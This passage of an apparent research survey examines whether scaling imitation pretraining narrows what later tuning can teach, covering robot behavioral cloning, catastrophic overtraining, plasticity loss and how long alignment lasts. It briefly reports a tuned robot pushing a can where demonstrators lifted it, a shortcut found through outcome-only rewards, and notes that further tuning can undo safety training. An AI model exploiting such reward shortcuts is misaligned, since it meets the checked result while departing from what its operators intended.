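A robot's actions are also continuous. A language model's softmax gives every token some probability, but a robot policy outputs numbers such as joint angles, and these may stay very close to the recorded values. Suppose a cloned policy lowers its gripper to a height that varies with a standard deviation of 2 millimeters, and a new cup requires a grasp 2 centimeters lower. If the heights follow a bell curve, the robot would need more than $10^{22}$ attempts to reach the cup by chance. Reinforcement learning can't reward the lower grasp, because the robot will almost certainly never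 try it.

### Actions missing from the demonstrations

In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker and colleagues analyze how a policy comes to lack an action that its demonstrator would take. They say that a policy $\pi$ achieves demonstrator action coverage with parameter $\gamma > 0$ if, at every step, in every state $s$ and for every action $a$,

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \ge\ \gamma\,\pi^\beta(a\mid s),$$

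where $\pi^\beta$ is the demonstrator's own policy. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the robot takes each of the demonstrator's actions at least a tenth as often as the demonstrator does, so it may need ten times as many samples to produce one of them. In general the cost is a factor of $1/\gamma$. This is stricter than the coverage profile for language models, which averages over the data and so hardly registers the loss of a rare action.

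Suppose a demonstrator steers around a person's hand 70% of the time when it enters the workspace, slows down 20% of the time and stops 10% of the time. If the recordings contain ten such moments, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that none shows a stop. In that case, the counts might look like this.

| Action | Demonstrator's true rate | Count in the data | Cloned policy | Posterior policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
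| Steer around the hand | 70% | 8 | 80% | 69% |
| Slow down | 20% | 2 | 20% | 23% |
| Stop | 10% | 0 | 0% | 8% |

Cloning copies the observed fractions, so this robot never stops for a hand, and no positive $\gamma$ satisfies the definition. The posterior policy instead averages over all the demonstrators that could have produced these counts, treating every mix of actions as equally plausible beforehand. With $A$ possible actions, the average is

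$$\frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A},$$

where $T(s)$ is the number of recorded visits to the state and $T(s,a)$ is the number in which the demonstrator took action $a$. The robot now stops about 8% of the time. Its $\gamma$ is 0.77, so seeing a stop takes about 1.3 times as many samples as it would from the demonstrator.

Proposition 2 in the paper shows that a gap like this can defeat later tuning. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/8, Wagenmaker and colleagues construct two environments and a demonstrator for which cloning fails at least half the time unless the number of demonstrations satisfies

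$$T \ge \frac{1}{20\varepsilon}.$$

Failure means that no policy limited to the cloned policy's actions comes within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's expected reward. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the condition is 50 demonstrations. Running the cloned policy more often doesn't help, because its runs never include the action that would reveal which of the two environments it is in. Whatever a learner concludes from those runs, its expected reward will be at least 0.5 below the best possible in at least one of the environments.

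The proposition establishes that such tasks exist but doesn't show that they are common. In many real tasks, the robot could succeed with a different action from the one it lost.

A simple remedy is to have the robot occasionally take a random action, but this also hurts performance in states where the data already show what to do. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, in some environments, a policy cloned from $T$ demonstrations can keep its performance guarantee only if the share of random actions is at most roughly $\log T/T$. As the number of demonstrations grows, the robot must therefore act randomly less often, and it needs more samples to recover a missing action this way.

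The posterior policy avoids most of this drawback because it adds variety mainly in states with few recordings. Wagenmaker and colleagues mix a small share of it into the cloned policy. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the mixture keeps the same performance guarantee and needs about $A+H$ times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce one of the demonstrator's less common actions, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task. They also prove that no method with that guarantee can reduce this factor much below $A$.

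### Adding noise where the data are thin

Continuous actions can't be counted, so in the practical version the developer estimates uncertainty by training a set of networks to predict the demonstrator's action, each on a different random resampling of the demonstrations. Where their predictions differ, the data leave the right action uncertain. The developer then trains the policy by ordinary imitation, but adds noise to the recorded actions in proportion to how much the predictions differ.

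Wagenmaker and colleagues tested this on Robomimic and LIBERO, two collections of simulated robot-arm tasks with demonstrations. In one set of tests, they tuned the policies with a form of Best-of-N sampling. They first had the robot make 2,000 attempts and trained a network on these to estimate how good each action was. Then, at each step, the policy proposed several actions and the robot took the one with the highest estimate. The table also includes a version with the same amount of noise in every state.

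| Tasks | Cloning: before tuning | After | Equal noise: before | After | Posterior noise: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Lift | 71.0% | 68.1% | 68.0% | 76.1% | 69.7% | 81.3% |
| Robomimic Can | 43.1% | 76.9% | 42.3% | 82.4% | 44.7% | 84.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 17.9% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 54.2% | 18.1% | 56.8% |
| LIBERO, 16 tasks | 22.2% | 36.3% | 20.9% | 47.6% | 23.5% | 63.4% |

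Before tuning, the three policies performed about equally well, so a developer comparing only success rates would have had no reason to prefer one. On LIBERO, Best-of-N tuning then raised the success rate by 40 percentage points for the policy with posterior noise and by 14 for the cloned policy. The policy with equal noise got about half of the extra gain over cloning. On Square, the choice of method made little difference. When the policies were tuned with reinforcement learning instead, posterior noise roughly halved the number of samples needed to reach 75% success on several Robomimic tasks.

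The real-robot test used ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts and Best-of-N tuning, the cloned policy went from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, and the policy with posterior noise went from 7 to 13. On a related task without demonstrations, picking up a banana, the cloned policy went from 2 to 10 and the policy with posterior noise went from 4 to 16. Twenty trials leave wide margins of error, but the difference is in the same direction as in simulation.

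A further experiment on the Lift task used one policy to make the practice attempts and another to propose actions afterward. When the cloned policy practiced and the posterior-noise policy proposed actions, success was 82.7%, as good as using posterior noise for both. With the roles reversed, it was only 29.4%. So in this case the cloned policy's practice provided enough information about which actions were good, but the cloned policy lacked the ability to propose them.

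### Why more varied demonstrations help

In the hand example, cloning failed because the data contained only ten relevant moments. With 100, the chance of missing every stop would be about 1 in 38,000, and the cloned and posterior policies would be nearly the same. More imitation data therefore widens the policy here, which contradicts the narrowing argument's first premise, that more imitation concentrates a model on fewer behaviors.

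The additional recordings have to include the states where data are scarce. Another 10,000 demonstrations without a hand in the workspace would leave the number with one at ten. Covering the demonstrator's actions also doesn't help if the demonstrator never shows the behavior needed for alignment. If the demonstrator never stops for a hand, a policy that never stops can still cover the demonstrator's actions perfectly.

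### Steering a policy without changing it

Several groups have used reinforcement learning to tune imitation-trained robot policies, and their results show how far a tuned robot can depart from the demonstrations. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy unchanged. Their method, DSRL, works on diffusion policies, which turn random noise into robot actions. In a given situation, the starting noise determines the action, and DSRL trains a small second network to choose that noise. If one noise sample in ten leads to a grasp from the left, and that grasp works best, the second network can learn to choose such samples every time.

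A real robot arm trained on ten demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 trials. After about 40 practice episodes with DSRL, it succeeded in 9 of 10. A standard reinforcement learning method given the same demonstrations, but no cloned policy to start from, never succeeded, even when a person stepped in to correct it. DSRL also improved π0, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. After 80 practice episodes, π0 turned on a toaster in 18 of 20 trials, up from 5.

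Steered behavior stays close to the demonstrations because the frozen policy outputs only actions similar to those it was trained on. But the robot can combine these actions into sequences that the cloned policy doesn't complete. In another set of simulations, DSRL learned only from recorded movements labeled with rewards. Steering raised the cloned policy's success rate from 0% to 88% on one task and from 0% to 53% on another, but the rate stayed at 0% on two others, a large maze and a puzzle. As with the language models that learned to chain familiar functions, the cloned policy could fail at a whole task even when it could already produce the necessary steps.

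Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues also varied the starting policy on a simulated task of moving a can. Two policies with layers of 512 and 1,024 units began with almost the same success rate, but the larger one improved faster under steering. The researchers suggest that the larger policy had captured more ways to succeed. They also trained policies for 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 passes over the demonstrations, because they thought an overfitted policy might be harder to steer. The number of passes made almost no difference. The fine-tuned language models' success rate over many attempts fell within four passes, so the harm from repetition evidently depends on the setting. The robot policies were small networks tested on a single task, but neither result suggests that more thorough imitation made tuning harder.

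The quality of the demonstrations mattered more. A policy trained on recordings by inexperienced operators improved more slowly at first, then nearly caught up. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues conclude that steering works as long as the policy shows some ability to solve the task.

### A strategy that nobody demonstrated

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tuned the policy's own parameters in *SimpleVLA-RL* and found behavior absent from the earlier training. In the demonstrations for one simulated task, the robot grasped a can, lifted it and set it down beside a pot. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final result, the robot pushed the can into place without lifting it. They call this kind of discovery "pushcut".

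The demonstrations did not include pushing as a strategy, but the movements it requires may have been much closer to what they showed. A robot that reaches for a can and misjudges the grasp will push it a little, and an automatic check rewards any push that happens to end in the right place. Pushcut is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can find a new strategy close to familiar movements, but weaker evidence that it can find behavior that requires unfamiliar ones. It also shows a risk of rewarding only results, since the operators may have had a reason to lift the can.

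### Whether a robot's attempts become more alike

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of behaviors a robot tries. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to tune a VLA model that had started from a single demonstration. The model's attempts became steadily more similar during tuning, and its success rate leveled off early.

They then compared three ways of collecting training data. Training on 1,024 attempts per step worked much better than training on 512, but training on only the 512 most varied of the 1,024 attempts worked as well as training on all of them. Variety therefore mattered more to learning than the number of attempts used. This selection saved no robot time because the robot still had to make all 1,024 attempts.

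ExToken varies a policy's attempts without collecting extra ones. It sorts the demonstrations into six groups by how they look on video and labels each group. For folding clothes, for example, one group shows a crooked garment being straightened first, and another shows it being smoothed after folding. The policy learns to act according to the label, which ExToken then varies during reinforcement learning. On LIBERO, its average success rate was 98.2%, compared with 96.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of attempts. On four real-world tasks, its average was about six percentage points higher than a competing method's. Because each label stands for a group of demonstrations, this exploration also starts close to recorded behavior.

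A policy's attempts can grow more alike without leaving it fewer ways to succeed. In *Many Ways to Succeed*, the successful attempts became more varied. But a closer comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues for one of their two policies, π0, makes this gain in variety look more like sharpening. They drew 256 attempts from the fine-tuned policy in each of 32 task setups and used the successful ones as a reference set. They then measured how well the successes within a smaller number of attempts represented that set.

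With four attempts, the reinforcement-learning policy scored 73%, about the same as the fine-tuned policy with eight. With 32 or more attempts, the fine-tuned policy scored higher. When each policy supplied the same number of successes, those from the reinforcement-learning policy were slightly more varied, but the difference could have been due to chance. The clearest change was that collecting 64 successes took an average of 123 attempts after reinforcement learning, down from 258 before. Li, Liu and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly made it easier to reach successes the fine-tuned policy could already produce. Their reference set can't show whether this is right, because it contains only the fine-tuned policy's successes, so a new strategy would not count toward the score.

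Their method, DRIVE, gives successful attempts a bonus for differing from other attempts at the same task. They tested it on a two-armed robot that had to ring a bell and press a stapler, with unfamiliar objects nearby, a new background or different lighting. Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in 64% of these trials, and DRIVE in 75%. In simulation, shuffling the bonuses among the successful attempts gave worse results, so the improvement depended on rewarding real differences in behavior.

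DRIVE's successful paths differed visibly from one another in simulation, but Li, Liu and colleagues did not measure how far those paths were from the demonstrations. Because the method gives no bonus for failures, it doesn't help until the robot has succeeded at least once.

### Tasks the policy almost never solves

A robot may have to explore more deliberately to succeed for the first time. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) tests a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which the robot can earn before it has ever completed the task. A small network learns to recognize what the robot usually sees, and its errors measure novelty. The argument for this reward is that ordinary reinforcement learning only adds small random variations to actions, which seldom produce a long sequence of new steps.

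Yardımcı started with a version of the VLA model GR00T N1.7 that its developers had fine-tuned on ten long LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 74 of 100 trials on those tasks. On 65 of 90 other tasks, it failed all ten trials. Yardımcı ran reinforcement learning on the 90 tasks with and without the novelty reward. On the 65 unsolved tasks, the run with the reward succeeded in 3 of 1,156 attempts, and the run without it succeeded in 5 of 1,106.

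The novelty reward therefore showed no benefit, although the test was short. Each unsolved task received only about 17 attempts per run, with one run of each kind. A behavior that occurs once in 200 attempts has a 92% chance of not appearing in 17. There were also too few successes to show whether any used a strategy outside the demonstrations.

A measured success rate of zero doesn't always prevent a robot policy from learning a task, but no method in the two experiments Yardımcı cites reliably overcame it. Kingetsu and colleagues (2026) tuned another VLA model with random variation alone. The model learned to solve 10 of the 27 tasks on which its success rate had started at zero, but the other 17 stayed at zero, and three tasks it had partly solved fell to zero. Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a novelty bonus with random variation on tasks they considered hard. The success rate was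 10.5% with the bonus and 13.3% with random variation.

### Pretraining on more tasks

If people can demonstrate a missing task, the robot doesn't have to discover it. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether more imitation pretraining makes such demonstrations more or less effective. They pretrained robot policies on 15, 30 or 45 tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task at each of four levels of difficulty. They then used supervised learning, with no reinforcement learning, to fine-tune each policy on ten demonstrations per new task.

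The policies received a human's demonstration as a video or a written description, and had to do the same task in the robot's own scene. At the hardest level, the scene contained an object that works differently, such as a water tap instead of a teapot for filling a cup. The table gives average success on the new tasks after fine-tuning, over 15 model variants in simulation and four on real robots.

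| Robot's scene | Simulation: 15 tasks | 30 tasks | 45 tasks | Real robots: 15 tasks | 30 tasks | 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the video | 52% | 59% | 62% | 34% | 44% | 48% |
| Objects moved | 48% | 59% | 58% | 35% | 45% | 45% |
| Different object of the same kind | 34% | 36% | 41% | 31% | 37% | 49% |
| Object that works differently | 47% | 55% | 59% | 23% | 28% | 36% |

When the number of pretraining tasks increased from 15 to 45, success rose for 14 of the 15 variants in simulation and for all four on real robots. Policies trained only on the ten demonstrations averaged 35% in simulation and 25% on real robots. The improvement with more tasks is the opposite of what the narrowing argument predicts, but the number of demonstrations grew along with the number of tasks, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from variety.

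Three of the simulated variants did worse with pretraining than without it, averaged over the three amounts of pretraining. RDT-1B, for example, succeeded 21% of the time after pretraining and fine-tuning, but 35% of the time when trained only on the new demonstrations. So imitation pretraining can make a policy harder to adapt, even though more of it usually helped.

The new behavior in this experiment was close to what had been demonstrated, because the fine-tuning data showed the robots how to do each new task. Without those ten demonstrations, average success in simulation was 14% or lower at every level and did not improve with more pretraining tasks. Scaling imitation made the policies better at learning from demonstrations, but in simulation it did not let them do new tasks without being shown how.

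## Tuning models that had more or less pretraining

In their robot experiment, Zhou, Cai and colleagues gave every policy the same tuning after a different amount of imitation. Several groups have done the same with language models, and their experiments come closest to testing the narrowing argument's conclusion that scaling imitation limits which behaviors later tuning can produce. The results depend on the kind of tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, some small models with very long pretraining did worse than the same models with less pretraining. With reinforcement learning, more pretraining generally helped.

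### Loss sharpness and narrow outputs

Several of these studies explain their results with loss sharpness, which is how quickly a model's loss rises when its parameters change. This is different from a sharp output distribution, which puts most of its probability on a few outputs.

One model can have a much sharper loss than another even if its outputs are no narrower. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and "yes" and "no" are equally common in the data. Each model has one parameter and gives "no" a score of zero. The first model's score for "yes" is its parameter, and the second's is ten times its parameter. With both parameters at zero, both models answer "yes" half the time, so their output distributions are identical. Adding 0.1 to the first model's parameter raises its probability of "yes" to 52.5% and its loss by about 0.001. The same change to the second model raises its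 probability of "yes" to 73% and its loss by 0.12.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage from a small change $\Delta$ to a pretrained model's parameters $\theta$ as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta+\Delta)-\mathcal{L}(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the pretraining loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The damage grows with the square of the distance moved and with the curvature of the loss in that direction. Loss sharpness therefore affects how much a model forgets during tuning. A narrow output distribution affects whether tuning can find a behavior by sampling in the first place.

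### Catastrophic overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning on a dataset of assistant conversations, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token one. It also scored about 2% lower on several reasoning and question-answering tests, which put it level with the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. They call it catastrophic overtraining when more pretraining, beyond some point, makes a model perform worse after it is later modified. They chose the best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) separately for each checkpoint, so a badly chosen learning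 rate can't explain the result.

A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model began to get worse at about 2,500, so the larger model may have needed much more data before the effect appeared. The comparison gives no reason to think that more parameters cause the problem.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single training run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as number of tokens. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the trained parameters. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text.

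Perplexity after the noise followed a U-shaped curve as pretraining increased. It fell at first because the base model was improving quickly, then rose because the damage from the noise was growing faster than the base model improved. The turning point came earlier with more noise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

A simplified linear network suggests why. It learns features of the data in order of strength. With noise of variance $\gamma^2$ and data with $d$ dimensions, learning the $n$-th feature, of strength $\sigma_n$, changes the loss after noise by at least

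$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

For example, if $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 0.4 raises the loss by at least 0.04. Late in pretraining, each new feature improves the model only a little but adds another way for noise to raise the loss.

The harm was less consistent when Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each of the small models. They tuned on six tasks. With enough extra pretraining, performance on the new task eventually got worse for two of them, and perplexity on web text got worse for four. Long pretraining thus damaged what the model already knew more often than it damaged the ability to learn something new, the harm that the narrowing argument predicts.

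### Whether the data or the schedule is to blame

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. For a simple loss with curvature $h$, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. The distance shrinks only if

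$$h<\frac{2}{\eta}.$$

Training can settle only where the curvature is below 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, or below 200 at a learning rate of 0.01. Lowering the learning rate therefore lets the parameters settle in sharper regions of the loss. Language models are trained with more complicated optimizers, so this limit may not hold exactly for them.

To estimate sharpness in full-sized models, Rofin and colleagues added noise to the parameters and measured how much the outputs changed. In two of the models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and decayed at the end. Sharpness in both stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply during the decay. SmolLM3 also began to forget much more after fine-tuning just when the decay started. The number of tokens alone does not explain this, because it should have made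 forgetting grow throughout pretraining.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Many developers also switch to more curated text near the end of pretraining, which could contribute. The learning rate schedule may not be the whole cause, because the small models in the earlier study all finished with a learning rate of zero and still became more fragile when trained on more tokens. But if the schedule stretches to fit the run, a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so that comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of more tokens.

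Developers can reduce the fragility without using less data. Watts and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a model to have a low loss even after the worst small change to its parameters:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Here $\rho$ limits the size of the change. Models with 60 million parameters were pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code. Fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 with the standard optimizer but by only 0.1 with SAM, although both models learned the code equally well.

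SAM models also forgot less than standard ones with the same pretraining loss. On several datasets, standard models began to forget more as their pretraining loss fell, while SAM models kept improving over the range tested. Closer imitation of the corpus therefore doesn't by itself make a model forget more.

SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for each training step, but using it only near the end of training preserves much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with SAM. Compared with the usual recipe, this reduced forgetting by 31% after tuning on mathematics problems and by 35% after instruction tuning, but it didn't help after tuning on a music dataset. In the small models, higher learning rates and a shorter final decay also reduced forgetting. The best balance between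 learning and forgetting came from lowering the learning rate over only the last 5% of training, although a decay over 20% produced the lowest pretraining loss.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models pretrained with little or no decay often did as well as, or better than, those with a full decay after fine-tuning, despite a worse pretraining loss. The experiments included 1-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens.

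Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step, had a similar effect. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 140 tokens per parameter. Raising the weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 0.3 slightly worsened the pretraining loss, from 2.609 to 2.621, but improved reasoning performance after fine-tuning. Models with higher weight decay also adapted better to fine-tuning on safety examples.

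A developer can also reduce the harm from longer pretraining by changing how the model is tuned. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) returned to the OLMo-1B checkpoints and moved gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss instead of switching at once. Both this and keeping some pretraining text in the mix throughout tuning reduced the damage from overtraining.

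### Whether models lose the ability to learn

Plasticity loss is a decline in a model's ability to learn new things, as distinct from forgetting old abilities. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) measured plasticity loss by repeatedly interrupting pretraining to teach a copy of the model Vietnamese. They pretrained eight models, with 5 to 314 million parameters outside the token embeddings, on a repeating sequence of eight other languages. They trained each copy on 5 billion Vietnamese tokens, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and then discarded it.

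Pretraining at first made the larger models better at learning Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at it, but larger ones did so later. In their fitted formula, the decline begins after

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of parameters. For 1 billion parameters this gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion parameters about 9 trillion. Both figures are consistent with the OLMo results, although they extrapolate well beyond the largest model tested. Ten times as many parameters delay the decline by a factor of only 6.7. If developers increase tokens in proportion to parameters, very large models could therefore still reach it.

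This experiment bears on the dispute about schedules because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. The three smallest models, with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters, also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together, as in ordinary pretraining. So a falling learning rate isn't necessary for plasticity loss, at least in very small models with extremely long training. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens, or about 17,600 per parameter, to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test.

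The changes were also small. The 314-million-parameter model's score improved by a little over 1.5% before declining. These models had to learn Vietnamese as a new language from 5 billion tokens, whereas an aligned behavior usually combines skills a model already has. The result supports a concern that models learn more slowly after extreme amounts of pretraining, but not a claim that they can't learn aligned behavior.

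### Whether alignment lasts

The elasticity theory of Ji and colleagues, which treats training as compression, predicts how quickly further tuning weakens alignment. If the pretraining dataset is $k$ times as large as the alignment dataset, tuning on a small amount of other data should worsen the model's fit to the alignment data $k$ times as fast as it worsens the fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. With 3 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 30 million tokens of alignment data, $k$ is 100,000.

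The derivation represents text as a tree of possible continuations. It assumes that a model learns the tree perfectly down to some depth, that larger models reach greater depths, and that the datasets don't overlap. It also assumes that the frequencies of different texts follow a particular power law. Ji and colleagues name this last assumption as the theory's main weakness.

The theorem is also weak because it describes a model that learns all its data together, while in practice alignment comes after pretraining. The order matters. As in the LIMA experiment, a thousand examples at the end of training can turn a base model into an assistant, even though they are a negligible share of the combined data.

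Ji and colleagues also tested whether models resist alignment in the first place. They saved several checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones, and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but the differences on safety data were often small, such as 0.273 against 0.281 for one model. The two directions also used different texts, so the lower loss may be partly because one set was easier to predict.

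The experiments on scale measured how quickly models lost a tuned behavior, such as writing positive movie reviews, when they were tuned further toward the opposite behavior. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost the behavior faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama checkpoints showed the same pattern as pretraining increased from 2 to 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. Further tuning can also undo safety training.

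These results suggest that alignment may be less durable in models with more pretraining, but they don't show that such models are harder to align. The loss may also be faster in larger models because they learn faster from the new data used in later tuning. Tuning the models toward a third style, no more common in pretraining than the one they lost, would help distinguish this explanation from a tendency to return to pretrained behavior.

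Elasticity and catastrophic overtraining could both occur in a model with high loss sharpness, although they seem to conflict. In catastrophic overtraining, tuning damages what the model learned in pretraining, while in elasticity, the model tends to return to its pretrained behavior despite tuning. High sharpness could allow both because each training step would have a large effect, whether it taught a behavior or removed one. Rofin and colleagues similarly describe overtrained models as quicker both to learn new features and to forget old ones.

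Later work has both extended and revised the elasticity theory. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts it and applies it to individual training examples. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead explain the reversal by how concentrated the model's outputs are. In the simplest version of their theory, supervised fine-tuning on new data includes a force on the probability of aligned answers equal to

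$$-\pi^+\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^+)^2+\pi^-\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^-)^2.$$

Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of aligned and other answers, and $\tilde\pi_i^+$ and $\tilde\pi_i^-$ are the probabilities of each next token within those two groups. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are aligned. The first term is -0.9 if those answers all start with the same token, and -0.09 if their first tokens are split evenly among ten options. Varied alignment examples should therefore make alignment more durable, and experiments on safety tuning were consistent with this.

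In this theory, narrow outputs matter for alignment, but the narrowness comes from the tuning data rather than the scale of pretraining. The effect also works in both directions, so a strongly misaligned model is easy to change too. Alignment training also has a lasting effect, since after further tuning had weakened a model's safety behavior, training on alignment data restored it faster than the original training had produced it. Huang and colleagues assume that how training on one example affects others stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, so their theory may not apply to very long tuning runs.

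### Reinforcement learning after more pretraining

Results from reinforcement learning are more favorable to scale. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on records of human chess games, where they could control the data and check every move. They then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles with sample lines of play to consider before each answer, and used reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete, correct solutions. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models with 20 to 680 million parameters.

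At a given amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles on the first try. The rank correlation between loss and success was -0.93 at the smallest amount of compute and -0.99 at the largest. Models with more pretraining data also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Shen and colleagues summarize both findings as

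$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}},$$

where $R$ is first-try success, $L$ the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The function $f$ gives success at the reference amount of compute, $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase. The formula covers only the range before success begins to level off.

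Success within 16 attempts, by contrast, rose with reinforcement learning in the smallest of these models but stayed nearly flat or fell slightly in the larger ones. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised it more. In this setting, closer imitation of human games made correct solutions easier to find by sampling, which is the opposite of what the narrowing argument implies.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened an incorrect move that the model already favored. This mixture helps explain why first-try success rose without consistent gains over 16 attempts. However, sampling could already find some of the correct moves that started below 5%, since a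 move with a 4% probability has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts.

A smaller test on mathematics gave similar results. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens and saved 14 checkpoints. They decayed the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, which removes one of the problems with the OLMo-1B comparison. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the checkpoints with more pretraining succeeded more often on the first try and improved faster.

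This doesn't contradict catastrophic overtraining, because the longest run had only 200 tokens per parameter, less than a tenth of the amount at which OLMo-1B began to get worse. The results also match those of Bansal and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning worked better from later checkpoints. But in chess and mathematics, an automatic check could identify success, and the pretraining data contained many examples of the relevant skills. Neither test shows what happens to a behavior that becomes rarer as the corpus grows.

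### What this implies for preference tuning

None of these experiments varied the amount of pretraining and then applied RLHF or DPO. Springer and colleagues used a dataset known for its preference comparisons, but they used it for supervised fine-tuning. Their results apply to preference tuning only if it disturbs the parameters in a similar way, and it may disturb them less. Bansal and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning lowered scores outside mathematics, while reinforcement learning hardly changed them.

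The KL penalty in RLHF could also limit the damage. In the linear network that Springer and colleagues analyzed, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model delayed the harm from overtraining but also made the model learn the new task less well. An overtrained model might therefore keep its general abilities during preference tuning but adopt the preferred behavior less fully. Their penalty applies to the network's learned mapping, whereas the KL penalty applies to a language model's output probabilities, so the trade-off may differ.

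The chess study is closer to RLHF in that its models learn from their own attempts. But its reward is always correct, while a reward model trained on human choices makes mistakes. The study therefore can't show whether models with more pretraining would still improve faster when some rewards are wrong.

A direct test would start with checkpoints of one model that differ only in the amount of pretraining, and give each the same final learning-rate decay. Before tuning, researchers would count how many samples it takes to see a behavior such as asking for clarification. They would then apply the same preference tuning to every checkpoint, measure how often the behavior appears, and measure it again after further tuning on an unrelated task. This would distinguish a behavior that tuning never produces from one that the model learns slowly or soon loses.

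## Which aligned behaviors depend on pretraining data

The third premise of the narrowing argument is that scaling up imitation makes models lose behaviors that alignment needs, such as honesty, refusing to help with harm, admitting uncertainty and accepting correction. Base models already have at least the beginnings of the first three. Human writing offers less support for accepting correction, especially being switched off, but scale doesn't cause that gap.

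### Refusals and honesty before tuning

Base models can refuse harmful requests before any tuning, even though "I can't help with that" is not an obvious thing to predict from web text. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions in a chat format to each of three base models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They always took the most likely next token and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common refusing phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. At the base models' rate, there would be plenty of refusals to reward during tuning.

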